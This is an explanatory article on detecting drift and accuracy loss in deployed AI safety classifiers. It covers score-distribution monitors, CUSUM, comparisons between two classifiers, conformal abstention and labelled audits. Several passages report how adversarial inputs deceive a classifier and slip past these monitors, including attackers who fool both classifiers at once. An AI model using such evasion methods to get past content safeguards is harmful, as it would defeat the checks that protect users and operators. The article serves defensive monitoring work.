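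Comparing scores reveals smaller changes than comparing verdicts. Suppose an update lowers z by 0.2 for every message. A message that scored 0.90 now scores 0.88 and keeps its verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so comparing verdicts would miss the change for that message. If the operator sees only verdicts and an update changes 0.3% of them, a set of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict changed.

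Researchers have developed similar checks for language models that customers can query but not inspect. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares the texts a model produces for the same prompts at different times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead uses the probabilities of the returned tokens, and reports that these reveal changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. One-token prompts worked almost as well as longer ones. Short prompts save money because, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out, the operator pays for them again at every check.

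Rounding noise also changes scores slightly from day to day, so the operator first has to measure how much the scores vary when nobody has changed anything. Labels on the stored messages would show whether an update made the verdicts better or worse, but only for old messages. Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector would have passed a replay check every day for nine months while its miss rate rose.

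### Comparing score distributions

Leong's monitor checks whether the scores of recent messages still look like earlier ones. It needs no labels and works in four steps:

1. It stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and never changes them.
2. It keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores. Each new score replaces the oldest.
3. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of reference scores at or below x and the same share for the window. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
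4. It raises an alarm if the largest gap exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the reference contains ten scores: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40. The window contains 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The table shows the gap at five values of x.

| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Window scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
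| 0.12 | 80% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The KS statistic is 0.6. If both sets of scores came from the same source, a gap at least this large would appear in about 5% of comparisons with ten scores on each side. With 100 on each side, a gap of 0.20 or more would appear in about 4%. But the monitor makes a new comparison after every message, so the largest chance gap over hundreds of messages will usually exceed the gap from a single comparison.

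Leong therefore set the threshold by simulation. For each classifier, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift through the monitor and recorded the largest gap in each. The threshold was the 97th percentile of these 50 values. In one experiment with a window of 100, it was 0.29.

### What the monitor detected

Leong tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs.

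A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm came after the shift began and a separate stream without a shift caused no alarm. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). Every shifted stream eventually caused an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of alarms that came too early or on the unshifted stream. The mean delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100.

The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. These figures are averages over both window sizes, in inputs.

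| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) | Public jailbreaks | Deceptive additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

Delays this short are possible only because every input after the onset was shifted. In a window of 100, k new inputs can change the gap by at most k/100. If only 4% of traffic shifts, a typical window contains four shifted inputs, which add at most 0.04 to the gap. In a simulation by Leong, about 20% of traffic had to shift for the monitor to detect the change in 80% of runs.

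An alternative called CUSUM adds up how far each score lies above its usual level, minus a fixed allowance, so that small excesses accumulate. In the same simulation, it detected the change when 4% of traffic was shifted, after about 930 inputs. The original monitor also improved with more reference scores. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, it detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500.

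False alarms are a bigger practical problem than the delay. Of the 800 unshifted streams, each 500 inputs long, 5.6% caused an alarm. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would get more than 100 false alarms daily. The service would have to monitor a small sample of messages or set a much higher threshold.

The false-alarm rate also rises when ordinary traffic is more varied than the traffic used to set the threshold. Leong tested DeBERTa on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, and the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the mixed traffic. CUSUM gave conflicting results in this experiment, with a false-alarm rate of 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

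Leong's paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version corrects nineteen points. Leong repeated all 800 runs after fixing errors in the monitoring code, and the detection rate barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.8%.

### A shift is different from a loss of accuracy

Leong constructed the shifts, mostly by sending harmful prompts after harmless reference prompts. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts higher scores, so correct scores could trigger the monitor's alarm. Leong did not measure whether accuracy fell.

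One of the five shifts shows that an alarm doesn't require harmful content either. Its texts were long and harmless except for a harmful passage inside each, but the test software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless content from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still raised alarms after an average of 25 to 47 inputs, depending on the classifier.

The monitor did worst when Leong streamed 22 inputs that had deceived DeBERTa, missing the change in 38 of 40 runs. Most of these inputs scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless messages, so the distribution of scores hardly changed. The sample is small, but the same problem applies to any monitor that uses only the deceived classifier's scores.

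Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to distinguish data shifts that reduce a model's performance from those that don't. Their monitor measures disagreement between predictive models instead of flagging any change in the data. They tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data, not on safety classifiers.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs several monitors side by side on a toxic-comment classifier, because an overall comparison of texts can miss a small rise in attacks on one group. The monitors also track the classifier's uncertainty, the share of comments it flags and the share that are toxic but missed. An alarm from any monitor triggers retraining. However, the monitor for missed comments used the correct labels in the experiments, and for live use Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as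 delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

Sandoval and Topcu estimate errors from the guard model's activations. They train one small classifier to estimate the probability that a passed message is a miss, and another to estimate the probability that a flagged message is a false alarm. If the first classifier's estimates are calibrated, their average over the passed messages gives the share that are misses. The method requires access to the model's internals and examples labelled under the operator's own policy.

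Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on Llama Guard 3 by adding messages from a harm category that was absent from the estimators' training data. The share of these messages rose gradually from zero to 30% over 19,000 inputs. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. The median share at the alarm was 11.5%, after about 420 messages from the new category. Nobody had adapted these messages to make the estimators fail. Sandoval and Topcu warn that accuracy can also change without affecting the counts they monitor.

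### Comparing two classifiers

An attack that works on one classifier may fail on another, so a large difference between their scores can reveal the attack. Leong collected 49 altered harmful inputs that DeBERTa scored as safe. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard 3's flagged 37 of them (75.5%). When Leong replaced the adversarial additions with random ones of the same length, the comparison flagged only six of the 49, so it wasn't just detecting odd text.

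Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as DeBERTa but different training, flagged 46 of the 49, so the second classifier didn't need a different architecture.

These rates come with many false alarms. Leong set the limit for a suspicious difference so that 5% of unaltered inputs exceeded it. If the same share of ordinary traffic did, a service with a million messages a day would flag 50,000 of them. In another test, GPT-4o mini, a general language model, gave fewer false alarms. It rated 41 of the 49 deceptive inputs as unsafe, but only seven of 1,000 harmless prompts. When Leong translated the harmful prompts into Spanish, GPT-4o mini caught 31 of 49.

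An attacker who knows about the comparison can make it less useful by trying to deceive both classifiers. In a test where the attacker had the weights of both, both scored 11 of 20 harmful inputs as safe after the attack, though some had already scored as safe before it. Of the 13 inputs that both classifiers had originally flagged, the attack succeeded on six. In a further test, the attacker also tried to keep the two scores close together. This failed on 14 of 20 inputs with one pair of classifiers but on only three of ten with another pair, so it would be unwise to rely on the more favourable result.

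Leong suggests sending a message to human review if the first classifier passes it but the second gives it a moderately high score, and treating the message as a suspected attack if the second score is at least 0.99. This comparison can't detect a failure when both classifiers make the same mistake.

### Abstaining when the verdict is uncertain

After an alarm, a system could stop deciding uncertain cases automatically. Leong tested this with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels. For each labelled example, the operator calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. The operator then sets a limit q so that about 90% of these values are at or below it. If the classifier assigns a new message probability s of being harmful, the set includes "harmful" if 1 − s ≤ q and "harmless" if s ≤ q.

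If q is 0.3, a message with a score of 0.9 gets only the label "harmful", and one with a score of 0.1 gets only "harmless". At a score of 0.5, neither label qualifies if q is 0.3, and both qualify if q is 0.8. In either case, the system abstains and can ask a person. Coverage is the share of messages for which the set of qualifying labels contains the correct one. It is at least 90% if new messages come from the same source as the examples.

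The coverage guarantee no longer holds when traffic shifts. For Llama Guard 3, coverage fell from 89% on the original prompts to 17.5% on paraphrased harmful ones. The usual correction gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new messages. To find them, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish embeddings of the old examples from those of the new messages.

This correction often failed because the embeddings had many dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so no old example appeared to resemble the new messages. All the old examples received the same minimum weight, and the correction had almost no effect. Llama Guard's coverage on the paraphrased prompts rose only to 19%. DeBERTa avoided the problem, and its coverage recovered from 39.5% to 78.5%.

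Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, and a system that always returned both labels would have 100% coverage while leaving every decision to people. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new messages all harmful, so the test mixed a change in wording with a change in the correct labels.

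### Labelling fresh samples

Detecting a drop in accuracy directly requires correct labels, and it is difficult to find enough misses. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages, the classifier passed 989,110, including 100 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 3,000 random passed messages would find 0.3 misses on average, or 0.6 if the number of misses doubled, so the sample would probably not reveal the increase.

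Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the passed messages with high scores. Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed messages. A reviewer who reads a random 1,500 of these finds nine misses on average. Each represents about 6.7 misses (10,000/1,500), which gives the correct estimate of 60. Reviewers will still rarely find the other 40, which are likely to include attacks that the classifier wrongly scored as clearly harmless. Reviewing messages on which two classifiers disagree is also useful.

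Operators can also collect new attacks from outside the service, as Piet and colleagues did. If they collect 100 new jailbreaks a month, a classifier with a 0.2% miss rate has an 82% chance of catching all of them. If the miss rate rises to 5.5%, that chance falls to 0.35%, so a single month's collection would almost certainly reveal the decline. The collection would not show how common such attacks are in the service's own traffic.

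The classifier's own verdicts can't serve as labels for an audit, because a classifier scored against its own verdicts would always appear 100% accurate. The verdicts can still be useful for retraining. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, which reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, and they warn that the method fails on completely new attacks.

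Sandoval and Topcu combine an alarm with an audit. After an alarm, the operator labels new messages and uses some to update the error estimators and others to check the result. With a limited number of labels, this restored the previous standard in 79 of 100 cases. If the update fails, the operator has to fine-tune the guard model itself. In their experiments, a language model supplied the labels, so any systematic error in them would affect both the update and the check.

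### What deployers document

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still emerging. They list detecting drift as a challenge and leave open how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, customers can request the dated version omni-moderation-2024-09-26 or the alias omni-moderation-latest. Customers who use the alias need to replay their stored messages regularly. OpenAI recommends using the category scores for logging, audit trails and human-review queues, and advises against using them to block content automatically. OpenAI built the dated version's training data from de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples.

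The published accuracy figures for the dated version come from evaluations OpenAI ran for the release on 26 September 2024, and OpenAI states that these don't cover more recent datasets. To measure how well the pinned version handles this year's messages, a customer has to label some of them.
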